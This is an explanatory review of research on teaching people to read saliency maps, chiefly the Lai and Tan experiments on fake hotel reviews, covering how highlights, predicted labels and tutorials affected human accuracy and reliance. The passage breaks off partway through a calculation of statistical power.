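# Training People to Read Saliency Maps: What the Studies Found, and Why It Added Little When Model Predictions Were Shown

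## What is a saliency map, and what does reading one involve?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. It colours the words of a text, or tints or outlines regions of a photograph, according to each one's feature attribution, the number that states its contribution to that prediction. Developers use these maps to check their models. Researchers have also hoped that the maps would help people who make decisions, such as doctors, judges, or readers wondering whether a hotel review is honest. Untrained people got little out of them, so several groups have tried teaching people to read the maps first. This training has helped somewhat when people then worked alone, but there is little sign that it adds anything when they also see the model's prediction. The main puzzle in this line of research is why the training adds so little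 in that case.

### One weight per word

The easiest model to draw a map for is a linear text classifier. It has a list with one weight per word. To classify a text, it adds up the weights of the words that occur there, adds a constant, and takes its answer from the sign of the total. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, used classifiers of this type to separate fake hotel reviews from real ones. They write the rule as

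ŷ = sign(w · x + b)

where x records which words the review contains, w holds the weights and b is the constant.

An example is the made-up review "Great location, small bathroom. My husband loved Chicago." Positive weights point to a deceptive review and negative ones to a genuine review, and the constant is −0.2. The weights below are invented, but the six largest point the same way as in the classifier that Ott and colleagues trained.

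| Word | Weight (invented) | Signed highlight | Unsigned highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +0.9 | dark red | dark blue |
| husband | +0.7 | red | blue |
| location | −0.6 | green | blue |
| my | +0.5 | light red | light blue |
| small | −0.5 | light green | light blue |
| bathroom | −0.4 | light green | light blue |
| loved | +0.2 | none | none |
| great | +0.1 | none | none |

The positive weights add up to 2.4 and the negative ones to −1.5. With the constant, the total is 0.7, so the classifier labels the review deceptive. Removing "Chicago" lowers the total to −0.2, which flips the label to genuine. In a linear model, the attribution is exact in the sense that removing a word changes the total by that word's weight.

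The colours follow *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), which highlighted the ten heaviest words of each review (the toy example marks six). Its signed highlights use red for words that favour "deceptive" and green for words that favour "genuine", with darker shades for heavier words. Its unsigned highlights use shades of blue, which show only how important a word is. Someone who sees the signed version can weigh the red against the green and make a fair guess at the model's answer. Someone who sees the unsigned version has six blue words and must decide which label each one favours. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) left out the sign so that the highlights would not give away the predicted label.

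### Where other models' numbers come from

Most current models have no list of word weights to print. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the review with random words deleted (15,000 samples in some of their tests) and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, in which copies closer to the original count for more and only a few words can receive a weight. Those weights, which can be positive or negative, form the map. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words. The map depends partly on which copies were randomly generated. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to that noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook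 LIME's uncertainty.

Other text models already contain numbers that look like importance scores. A model with attention gives each word, or piece of a word, a weight and uses these weights to combine the pieces before it computes its prediction. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) made a map from BERT, a widely used neural language model, by averaging twelve sets of attention weights from the last layer. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so the highlights are always unsigned. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradient-based importance and concluded that attention is not explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what "explanation" means.

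Most saliency maps for images start from gradients. A neural network's score for a class such as "lighthouse" changes smoothly with the pixels, so a program can calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and gives each pixel a number. XRAI pools such numbers over segments of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, where each cell covers a large area of the image, so it produces a soft blob. It is by far the most common method, appearing in 57.4% of the 68 user studies of image maps reviewed in Müller's (2024) *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. All of these maps show which parts of the image the network relied on, but not how it used them.

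These methods can disagree because they measure different things: how the prediction changes when words are removed, how heavily the model weights each word when combining them, and how much the score changes when the input changes slightly. Lai and colleagues list the ten most important words in a restaurant review according to several models and methods. For BERT, the attention list and the LIME list have only the word "enough" in common, and the attention list includes a full stop. Even for a linear classifier, whose weights can be read directly, the model's own list and LIME's list share only five of ten words. Two models that gave a review the same label did not always have more of their important words in common than two models that gave it different labels. A person who learns to read saliency maps therefore learns to read those of one model, made by one method.

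### Four uses of a map

A person shown the toy review with its signed highlights could use them to judge whether the review is fake. They could also try to predict the model's answer, which researchers call a simulation task, or to notice if the model is wrong about this review. With maps from two models side by side, they could choose the better model.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and could fit every quantitative measure of understanding they knew of under one of the first three. In their definitions, the function f gives each case's true label and g gives the model's label. Deciding the case means approximating f, simulation means approximating g, and spotting errors means knowing where f and g differ. When there are only two labels and the model's prediction is shown, spotting an error also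 decides the case, because anyone who knows that "deceptive" is wrong knows that the review is genuine.

A reader who can simulate a model, meaning predict its answers, cannot necessarily tell when those answers are wrong. The linear classifier in Lai and colleagues' tutorial study was right on 86.3% of its test reviews. A reader who used the maps to predict its answer every time, and then adopted that answer, would also score 86.3%. That is far better than most people manage alone, but the reader would catch none of the model's mistakes. To catch one, they would need to know something about hotel reviews that is not already in the classifier's weights. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to make the general point that people can learn about a model from an explanation derived from it, but cannot tell where the model errs unless they have some knowledge of the task to compare with the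 explanation.

Choosing between models can be easy even for people who would be poor at the other three. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection but 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". People don't need training to see that these words have nothing to do with religion. The second classifier, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw maps from both classifiers for six documents, with six words each. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though its accuracy on the held-out posts was lower.

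In another test, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the model after seeing ten of its predictions, and 3 still did after seeing the maps. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of the shift may come from asking the same students twice, but the effect is large. However, it concerns the model as a whole, and a student who knows that the model relies on snow still has to look at the animal to say whether it is a wolf.

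Müller's review suggests that this split is common. She separates tasks about the model, such as predicting its answer or judging whether it is biased, from tasks about the image itself. Maps helped less often in the image tasks, and mostly on cases the model got right, whereas in the model tasks they helped mostly on cases it got wrong. A good result for one use of maps is therefore weak evidence for another.

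### The hotel reviews

The main experiments on reading saliency maps for text all use one collection of hotel reviews. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fake opinion detection* that normally nobody can know whether an online review is genuine. Researchers often deal with this by paying people to write fakes. For this collection, Ott and colleagues paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers one dollar each. Each worker received the name and website of a Chicago hotel and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review written as if by a guest. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels, matched them to the fakes in length, and excluded first-time reviewers as the most likely to post fakes.

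Ott, Cardie and Hancock later did the same for negative reviews in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*. The catalogue entry for the *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022) lists another 400 fake reviews and 400 genuine ones, the latter from six travel and review sites. That makes 800 of each in total, or 40 of each per hotel. The "deceptive" labels are certain, but the "genuine" labels are only probably correct.

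People are bad at telling fake reviews from real ones. Ott and colleagues first tried Mechanical Turk workers as judges, but some of them seemed to click at random, so three student volunteers read 160 of the positive reviews, half of them fake. They got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, where guessing gives 50%, and the second and third students' scores were not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Three students is a small sample, but all of them tended to judge reviews real, and the second called fewer than 12% fake. They also barely agreed about which reviews were suspicious, so they are unlikely to have shared a useful cue. A linear classifier using single words reached 88.4% on the full set of positive reviews.

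Readers would not think to look for the cues that do work. The fakes contained more "I" and "my", although earlier research had linked lying to fewer such words. Ott and colleagues speculate that the writers were stressing their own presence to sound credible. The genuine reviews mentioned floors, bathrooms and location more often. The word "Chicago" counted towards "deceptive", and Lai and colleagues suggest in their tutorial study that this is because people who only imagine a stay name the city, while real guests name specific places. Some of these patterns may hold for fake reviews in general, but others may be limited to fakes written by American crowd workers who had half an hour and a hotel website to work from.

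### Copying people and finding what they miss

Lai and colleagues use the hotel task because it belongs to what they call the discovering mode, in which labels come from events in the world, such as who wrote the review or whether a defendant on bail committed a crime. A model trained on these labels can pick up patterns that people overlook, do not know or would find odd. In the emulating mode, people label the data, such as photographs of cats and chairs, and the model learns to reproduce their labels, so the human answer is correct more or less by definition. The two modes are the ends of a continuum. For example, a model that names bird species copies what an ornithologist can already do, but a beginner could discover many new patterns from it.

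Training in map reading is meant for tasks where a model finds patterns that people don't already know. People need little help to recognise a chair, so a map of a chair classifier is mostly useful to developers debugging it. On the hotel reviews, the classifier scores about 30 points higher than the students, and if people could learn even part of what its weights contain, they would judge better on their own. They might also learn which patterns are flukes of the data and discount them, but that is harder. With the snow behind the wolves, or "Posting" in a message header, viewers could compare the map with what they already knew and see that something was wrong. A reader who sees "Chicago" in dark red has no such knowledge, and cannot tell from the colour alone whether the word reflects a real pattern or an accident.

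## What did highlights and predicted labels do for people who had almost no training?

Lai and Tan measured how much highlights and predicted labels help people with almost no training, and their results are the baseline for later tutorials. They recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk and asked each to judge 20 hotel reviews. Beforehand, the workers practised on three reviews, with the same help on screen as in the real task, and saw the correct answer after each guess. They also had to pass an attention check. They earned five cents per review plus two cents for each correct answer, and the job took about 11 minutes on average.

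The model was again a linear classifier. It learned from 80% of the reviews, both positive and negative, and labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Each condition had 80 workers, and five of them judged each of the 320 reviews, for a total of 1,600 judgements. No worker took part in more than one condition.

### From no help to the model's answer

Lai and Tan arranged the kinds of help on a scale from full human agency, where people decide on their own, to full automation. They wanted to improve people's accuracy with as little influence from the model as possible, because in some areas the law or ethics require a person to decide. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score should not determine how severe a sentence is.

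At the end of the scale with the least machine help, the control group saw only the review and got 51.1% right, about what guessing would give. Another group saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in one colour, with a note that classifiers use these words to decide, and got 55.9%. The heatmap group saw the ten words in shades of blue, with the most heavily weighted word darkest, and got 57.6%. Neither display showed whether a word counted towards "deceptive" or "genuine". Instead of highlights, a fourth group saw the most similar deceptive review and the most similar genuine review from the training data, each with its label. This group got 54.4% and took the longest, 14.4 minutes on average.

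The gains over the control group were statistically significant for both kinds of highlights but not for the similar reviews (p = 0.056). Lai and Tan had expected the heatmap to work better than plain highlights, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.335). Even with the heatmap, people got only about one extra answer in 20 right.

Predicted labels helped more than highlights. Workers who saw the model's prediction, "deceptive" or "genuine", got 61.9% right. Those who were also told that the model was approximately 87% accurate got 74.6% right. These are gains of 10.8 and 23.5 percentage points over the control group, which Lai and Tan report as relative gains of 21% and 46%.

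Three more groups saw the predicted label with an explanation but without the accuracy figure. The table gives the results for all nine conditions, including how often people's answers matched the model's.

| Shown with the review | Accuracy | Followed the model | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% | – | – | – |
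| Highlights in one colour | 55.9% | – | – | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Predicted label | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

### Did the heatmap inform people or persuade them?

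A heatmap beside the label worked almost as well as the accuracy statement. To test whether workers were comparing the label with the highlighted words and learning when to believe it, Lai and Tan showed one group a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random. That group still got 69.3% right, so 7.4 of the 10.6 points that the real heatmap added to the label also appeared when the highlights were unrelated to the prediction.

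People followed the model more often with the real heatmap than with the random one (78.7% against 73.4%, p < 0.001). Lai and Tan take this as evidence that people got something valuable from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. But following the model more often is a sign of understanding only if the increase occurs when the model is right and not when it is wrong. With the real heatmap, people followed correct predictions 14.3 points more often than with the label alone, and wrong predictions 14.1 points more often. Compared with the random heatmap, the increases were 4.9 points for correct predictions and 8.2 for wrong ones. The model was wrong on only 13% of the reviews, so the figures for wrong predictions come from about 200 judgements per condition and are noisy. Still, they give no sign that the real highlights helped anyone catch a mistake. This may be because words with real weights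 look like better support for a label than random words do, whether or not the label is correct.

In all five conditions with a predicted label, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Lai and Tan conclude that people can tell the two apart to some extent, but the difference was statistically significant in only two conditions, the one with the accuracy statement and the one with the random heatmap.

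Accuracy can rise without any such ability. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when a model is right more often than not, people who follow it more often will score higher on average, even if they choose at random when to follow it. Workers who followed this model on a random 78.7% of the reviews would get about 71.2% right. The heatmap group got 72.5%, 1.3 points more. For the label alone, the same calculation gives 60.7%, and workers scored 61.9%, 1.2 points more. By this measure, people chose which predictions to follow about equally well with and without the heatmap, and nearly all of the gain came from agreeing with the model more often.

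Lai and Tan's exit survey, which asked workers whether the hints had influenced their decisions, fits this reading. Among workers who saw the label with a heatmap, those who said yes got 77.6% right, compared with 68.9% for the others. Among workers who saw only the heatmap, those who said yes did slightly worse than the others, at 56.6% against 58.2%. These are self-reports made after the fact, but they suggest that the hints' influence helped mainly when workers had a label to follow.

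The accuracy statement looks better on this count. Workers who saw it followed correct predictions 16.0 points more often than those who saw the label alone, and wrong predictions 9.8 points more often. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the five label conditions with a different method and reached a similar result. They compared the workers with an ideal decision-maker and divided the shortfall into the loss from following the model too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. The first loss was similar for the heatmap and the accuracy statement, but the second was smaller with the accuracy statement.

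Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the statement gives people information about how the model's answers relate to the truth, which a heatmap does not. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the same 87% appears above every review and does not show which ones the model gets wrong. Perhaps people who know that a model is usually right overrule it only when a review gives them a strong reason to. We cannot check this with Lai and Tan's data, because they did not record what each worker would have answered without the label.

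### Most people followed the model too little

Even the group that saw the accuracy statement fell 12.4 points short of the 87% that simply copying the model would have given them.

Workers also relied on the model less than the table seems to show. There are only two possible answers, so a worker who ignores the label will still match it about half of the time, and Lai and Tan's figures include these chance matches. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) avoids this problem by counting how often people revise their own predictions to match the model's. If workers' own answers would have matched the label half of the time, a match rate of 64.4% means that they adopted the label on roughly 29% of reviews. With the heatmap, that share doubles to about 57%.

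The survey provides little evidence that overconfidence explains this result. Only about 18% of workers overestimated how many reviews they had judged correctly, while about 40% underestimated it. However, they made these estimates after the task, and for most groups the scores they were estimating included the effect of the help.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, re-analysed these data with nine other data sets in which people received advice from a model. They conclude that people in the hotel task were poor at telling good advice from bad and took too little advice. Across the four data sets that included explanations, they found no clear overall pattern of explanations helping people tell good advice from bad. They also compared advice with a procedure in which a person and the model judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree.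 This procedure beat plain advice in all ten data sets. It did worse than advice with explanations or other additions in only three of 16 comparisons, all from the hotel task, where the second person did barely better than chance.

The large gap between people and the model also makes this experiment poorly suited to studying whether the two together can beat either one alone, according to Guo and colleagues. They calculate that even an ideal decision-maker who knew both the workers' and the model's answers would do only slightly better than the model alone. A heatmap might be more useful in a task where people know things that the model does not, but this experiment on hotel reviews could hardly show that.

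### A stated accuracy of 50% still raised trust

Lai and Tan then reran the label condition with false accuracy figures. The predictions stayed the same and were still 87% correct, but the line above the review gave the accuracy as 70%, 60% or 50%. For 60% and 50%, they also tried a version that spelled out the percentage as a frequency, such as "correct 5 out of 10 times".

| Stated accuracy | Accuracy of people's answers | Followed the model |
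|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| 87% (true) | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| 70% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 60% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| 60%, with frequency | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| 50%, with frequency | 65.1% | 66.8% |

Workers followed a model with a stated accuracy of 50% about ten percentage points more often than a model with no stated accuracy. On this task, 50% is no better than chance, so people who believed the figure had no reason to follow the model. Lowering the stated accuracy from 87% to 50% made workers follow the model only about five percentage points less often. Lai and Tan connect this with research on numeracy, which finds that people, including doctors, struggle to interpret numbers and act on them.

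Adding the frequency largely removed the effect at 50%, where the results no longer differed significantly from those with no figure. It made much less difference at 60%, where people still followed the model far more often than when they saw no figure. The workers happened to benefit from their misplaced trust because the model was much more accurate than stated. They would have gained nothing by trusting a model that was right half of the time.

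They also had little chance to find out how good the model was, since they had seen the correct answers to only three reviews. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that people's willingness to follow a model generally depends more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence, especially once they have seen it perform. The odd response to "50%" may therefore be weaker among people who use a model for longer.

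### Accuracy and agency

Lai and Tan conclude that accuracy trades off against human agency. People improved little until they saw the model's answer, but showing it, especially with a claim of high accuracy, may give them less say in the decision. Lai and Tan suggest that explanations can reduce this trade-off, because people shown a heatmap beside the label are nearly as accurate as those told that the model is 87% accurate, with less pressure to follow the model.

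This is hard to reconcile with how people behaved. They followed the model about equally often with the heatmap (78.7% of the time) and with the accuracy statement (79.6%), and the heatmap group accepted somewhat more of the model's wrong predictions. If agency includes being able to refuse bad advice, the heatmap did not give people more of it. The accuracy statement was also true and directly relevant to how much they should trust the model, whereas highlights could sway them even when the highlighted words were random. Lai and Tan warn that irrelevant details can increase trust. But workers who saw the accuracy statement finished fastest, in 8.3 minutes on average, so they may have thought less about each review.

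### Three practice reviews

Lai and Tan also doubt that the highlights by themselves caused the small gain seen when workers were shown only highlights. One of the three practice reviews was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my". A worker wrote that they had tried to match this pattern, because the practice reviews with the most "My's" and "I's" were the deceptive ones. The blue highlights don't show which label a word favours, but someone who has learned that "my" favours "deceptive" can read a blue "my" almost as if it were red.

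The gain might therefore not have occurred without the practice reviews. Lai and Tan had no group that skipped the practice, so this is a plausible guess based on what workers wrote. They proposed tutorials to explain the important words properly, and Lai, Liu and Tan built and tested such tutorials in 2020.

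## What did tutorials on a text classifier teach, and how far did they raise accuracy?

Lai and colleagues taught people the classifier's patterns before they began the task of judging reviews. They tested this in three experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers randomly assigned to six equal groups. Training raised accuracy by around five percentage points when people saw only the reviews, and apparently by about as much when they also saw highlights. It is still unknown whether training helps when people see the classifier's predicted label, because everyone who saw labels had also taken the tutorial.

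### Rules and worked examples

The simplest tutorial was a page of guidelines, which workers had to keep open for at least 30 seconds. Lai and colleagues wrote its six rules by paraphrasing findings from three papers on deceptive reviews. According to the rules, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband, a business trip or a vacation, and contain more verbs, superlatives, emotional terms and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location".

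The rules are easy to understand but hard to apply. Someone who learns that fake reviews contain more superlatives still doesn't know how many a genuine review has. The rules also leave out "Chicago", "I" and "my", although the classifier treats all three as signs of deception.

Other groups worked through ten reviews from the classifier's training data. Workers first guessed whether each review was genuine. The screen then showed the correct answer, the model's prediction and the ten most important words in red or green, with a sentence listing the words of each colour. Workers could move on after ten seconds. In one fake review, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green ones were "on", "that" and "very". A thoughtful reader might think of a reason for "Chicago", but "be" and "that" are hard to explain.

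One group got both kinds of teaching: the guidelines for 15 seconds, then ten examples, then the guidelines for another 15 seconds.

The model was right about all ten examples, which is unsurprising because a classifier does better on the reviews it learned from. But this made it look more accurate to workers than it was, since it makes between two and three mistakes in every 20 new reviews. The tutorial showed individual words that suggested the wrong answer, like the green ones above, but never a review where the colours taken together did so.

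### How the examples were chosen

With only ten examples, which ones people see could matter a lot. Lai and colleagues compared random examples with two sets that a program picked.

Both programs start from a number W_ij, the importance of word j in review i. It is zero unless the word is among the ten highlighted in that review. The overall importance of a word is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

where the sum runs over all the training reviews. A word with an importance of 0.9 in each of 100 reviews gets √90, or about 9.5. Because of the square root, a word needs four times as many appearances to count double, which stops the commonest words from swamping the rest.

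SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to accompany LIME, looks for the set S of up to ten reviews that covers the most important words:

maximise Σ_j 1(W_ij > 0 for some review i in S) × I_j

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A word's importance counts only once, however many of the chosen reviews contain it.

Lai and colleagues devised the other method themselves. They drew on education research which finds that people remember things better if they meet them again after a gap, a technique called spaced repetition. Their program maximises

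Σ_j 1(last_j − first_j ≥ 3) × I_j

where first_j and last_j are the positions in the tutorial of the first and last examples that highlight word j. A word counts only if it comes back at least three examples later.

Suppose that the tutorial has room for four reviews and there are five to choose from. The importances below are invented.

| Review | Highlighted words and their overall importance |
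|---|---|
| A | Chicago (5), my (4) |
| B | location (3), bathroom (2) |
| C | luxury (2) |
| D | floor (1) |
| E | Chicago (5), my (4) |

SP-LIME would choose A, B, C and D, which cover all six words for a score of 17. Review E would add no words that A doesn't already cover. The same four reviews score zero under spaced repetition because no word appears twice. The best order for spaced repetition begins with A and ends with E, such as A, B, C, E, where "Chicago" and "my" appear in positions 1 and 4 and earn 9 points. The order A, E, B, C contains the same reviews but scores zero because the words repeat too soon.

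There are too many possible sets of ten reviews to check them all, so for SP-LIME the program adds one review at a time, always the one that raises the score most. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. The guarantee depends on each new review adding less as more words are covered. It doesn't apply to spaced repetition, where a word's first appearance adds nothing to the score until the word appears again.

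Both formulas select examples to cover the model's vocabulary. They give no weight to whether a person could understand the patterns in an example, so "be" and "that" can appear in the tutorial as easily as "bathroom".

### Accuracy without assistance

In the first experiment, workers took one of five tutorials or none and then judged 20 new reviews with no help on screen. They earned $2.50 plus five cents for each correct answer.

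| Tutorial | Accuracy | Gain over no tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 5.8 points |
| Ten random examples | about 61% | about 6 points |
| Ten examples by spaced repetition | 57.9% | 3.3 points |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 4.6 points |

The figure for random examples is an estimate from the significance tests. When groups are the same size, a smaller p-value means a larger difference, and the p-values for comparisons with the untrained group were 0.007 for random examples and 0.0175 for guidelines. The SP-LIME group also did better than the untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

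Every tutorial group was more accurate than the control group, but only the guidelines and the random examples beat it by a statistically significant margin. Taken together, the four tutorial groups in the table averaged about five points above the control, or one more correct review in 20, which would be very unlikely by chance. So tutorials seem to help people who then work alone, though they close less than a fifth of the gap between the control group's accuracy and the model's 86.3%.

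Lai and colleagues had preregistered more ambitious predictions. They expected examples to beat guidelines, chosen examples to beat random ones, spaced repetition to beat SP-LIME, and the combination to beat everything else. But no tutorial differed significantly from any other, and random examples probably scored highest, so choosing the examples had no visible benefit.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from saliency maps. The guidelines contained no map and worked about as well as the examples. In the examples, workers saw highlights and also learned the correct answer after each guess, and no group got this feedback without the highlights. Feedback alone can teach a good deal. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Those who were told the answer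 after every pair became more accurate, and better at judging how sure to be, than those who were told nothing until the end. The hotel reviews are probably harder to judge, but feedback on ten guesses might explain some or all of the gain from the examples.

Workers liked the tutorials more than their scores would suggest. Of the 400 who took one, 73.8% called it useful, including 90% of those given guidelines combined with examples. Random examples were rated useful significantly less often than guidelines or the combination, but workers who saw them scored at least as well, so learners' opinions are evidently a poor measure of whether a tutorial helped.

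### What students took from the tutorials

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students take a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews while thinking aloud. Four students took each of four versions: guidelines, SP-LIME examples, spaced-repetition examples, and guidelines with spaced-repetition examples.

All eight students who had seen the guidelines remembered and used a couple of the rules. But the four who had seen only the guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted to look at them during the test.

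Of the 12 students who had seen examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". The classifier does roughly the same thing, but with thousands of precise weights instead of three unweighted words. People may not be able to learn much more than this from ten reviews.

All 12 participants were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Some of the reasons were good. One student called a review deceptive because it offered nothing specific, which is close to one of the guidelines the student had not seen. Other reasons had no basis in the model, such as one student's belief that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

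The students asked for explanations of why each word mattered, which Lai and colleagues agree the tutorials lacked. They suggest having learners propose their own theories and test them on the model, for example by deleting a sentence and seeing whether the prediction changes. People who knew the reason for a pattern could also recognize where it stops working. Someone who knew why fake reviews name the city so often would not be suspicious of a New York hotel review that compares the place with Chicago.

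However, that kind of understanding could do little to improve workers' accuracy in these experiments. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so "Chicago" was as good a cue in the test as in the tutorial, and workers who memorised it could do just as well without knowing why it worked.

### Highlights and labels after a tutorial

Keeping the highlights on screen might help if people can't remember the patterns. In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and then judged 20 reviews with one of six levels of assistance. Lai and colleagues chose this tutorial because workers liked it best and the others were no more effective, although its gain in the first experiment had fallen just short of significance (p = 0.10).

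The trained workers again got about 60% right without assistance. Unsigned highlights did not significantly improve their accuracy (p = 0.67), but signed highlights raised it to about 70%.

The result for unsigned highlights suggests that most workers had not learned which label each word favoured, although the examples were supposed to teach this. Readers need that knowledge to use unsigned highlights, so if workers had learned it, the blue marks should have made the words easier to find and use. Trained workers may already have been noticing the words without help, but then red and green highlights should have added less than the roughly ten points they did. Those colours probably helped by showing workers which label each word favoured.

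Three further groups saw signed highlights and the predicted label. The second of these groups could also open the guidelines by pressing a button, and the third had the guidelines and was also told that the model was about 86% accurate. The third group did best, but none of the three did significantly better than the group with signed highlights alone. One reason is that signed highlights already nearly reveal the predicted label. All of these groups stayed well below the model's own accuracy of 86.3%.

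Among the 320 workers who had signed highlights, 26 (8.1%) got more of their 20 reviews right than the model did, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a hint that people and models together could outperform models alone. But with only 20 reviews, a person who is right 70% to 72% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would beat the model by luck about 7% to 9% of the time. The 26 workers may therefore have had no special ability to correct the model, and the change from the first experiment is mostly what higher average accuracy would produce.

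Workers also trusted the model's correct predictions significantly more than its wrong ones. The experiment had no untrained workers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the tutorial taught them to do this.

### Training with three kinds of highlights

The third experiment did include untrained workers, as only half of the participants took a tutorial. All of them saw highlights during the test but no predicted labels. The highlights came from the linear classifier's weights, BERT's attention weights or LIME applied to BERT. The tutorial used ten spaced-repetition examples chosen for the model and type of highlight each worker would see later. Lai and colleagues left out the guidelines because these came from research on linear models.

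Training raised accuracy with all three kinds of highlights. It accounted for 4.9% of the variation in workers' scores (p < 0.001). If scores varied about as much as in the first experiment, the average gain was between five and six points, roughly the same as tutorials had produced for people without highlights. This would fit a tutorial that mainly taught facts about fake reviews, which are useful with or without a map, and did little to teach people to read one, but the estimates are too rough to be sure.

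The kind of highlight mattered more, accounting for 13% of the variation. Workers did best with the linear classifier's highlights, reaching about 70% accuracy after training. They did worst with BERT's attention weights, even though BERT is the more accurate classifier and labeled 90.9% of test reviews correctly.

Part of this is because only the attention highlights were unsigned, but that doesn't explain why the linear classifier beat LIME. A linear classifier gives each word a fixed weight, so whatever a worker learns about "my" in the tutorial stays true in the test. In BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so a lesson from one review may not apply to the next.

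Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found something similar with hotel reviews when they showed highlights during training and removed them for the test. Participants tried to lower the model's confidence by editing reviews. Weights from a linear model helped them, as did weights from a linear model that imitated BERT, but common methods for explaining BERT's individual predictions did not. People seem able to learn a fixed list of cues, even if it only roughly describes BERT, the better model.

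### Tutorials beside a predicted label

None of the three experiments both showed labels to trained and untrained people and assigned the training at random, so we cannot tell from them what a tutorial adds when labels are on screen.

| On screen during the test | Was the tutorial randomised? | Effect of the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| The review only | Yes, in experiment 1 | 3 to 6 points |
| Highlights without a label | Yes, in experiment 3 | about 5 to 6 points on average (estimate) |
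| Highlights with a label | No, all workers in experiment 2 had it | unknown |

The claim that tutorials add nothing when the predicted label is shown comes from comparing the second experiment with the earlier one by Lai and Tan, where workers had only three practice reviews. Lai and colleagues write that the best accuracy in the second experiment was not significantly better than in the earlier study, but they note in a footnote that the comparison is only qualitative because the two studies recruited and randomised participants separately.

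That caution is justified because the studies differed in more than the tutorial. Workers in the earlier study saw blue highlights beside the label, those in the later one saw red and green highlights, and the pay was different. Most importantly, the groups with no tutorial and no other help scored 51.1% in the earlier study and 54.6% in the later one. With a gap of 3.5 points between these groups, a real tutorial effect of five points could easily shrink to almost nothing or nearly double when compared across the studies.

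The comparison rules out a large benefit from the tutorial. If the tutorial had made people good at using labels, workers in the second experiment should have come close to 86%, and they fell far short. But the comparison provides very little evidence about a benefit of the size that the tutorials produced elsewhere.

### Could a study of this size have found a small gain?

Even an ideal comparison might have missed a five-point gain with groups this small. Each group had 80 people who judged 20 reviews each. A person whose true accuracy is 70% will not get exactly 14 right every time. Luck alone gives their score a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of

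√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Differences between people add to this. The p-values in the first experiment imply a standard deviation in accuracy of about 11.5 points among people who had no help.

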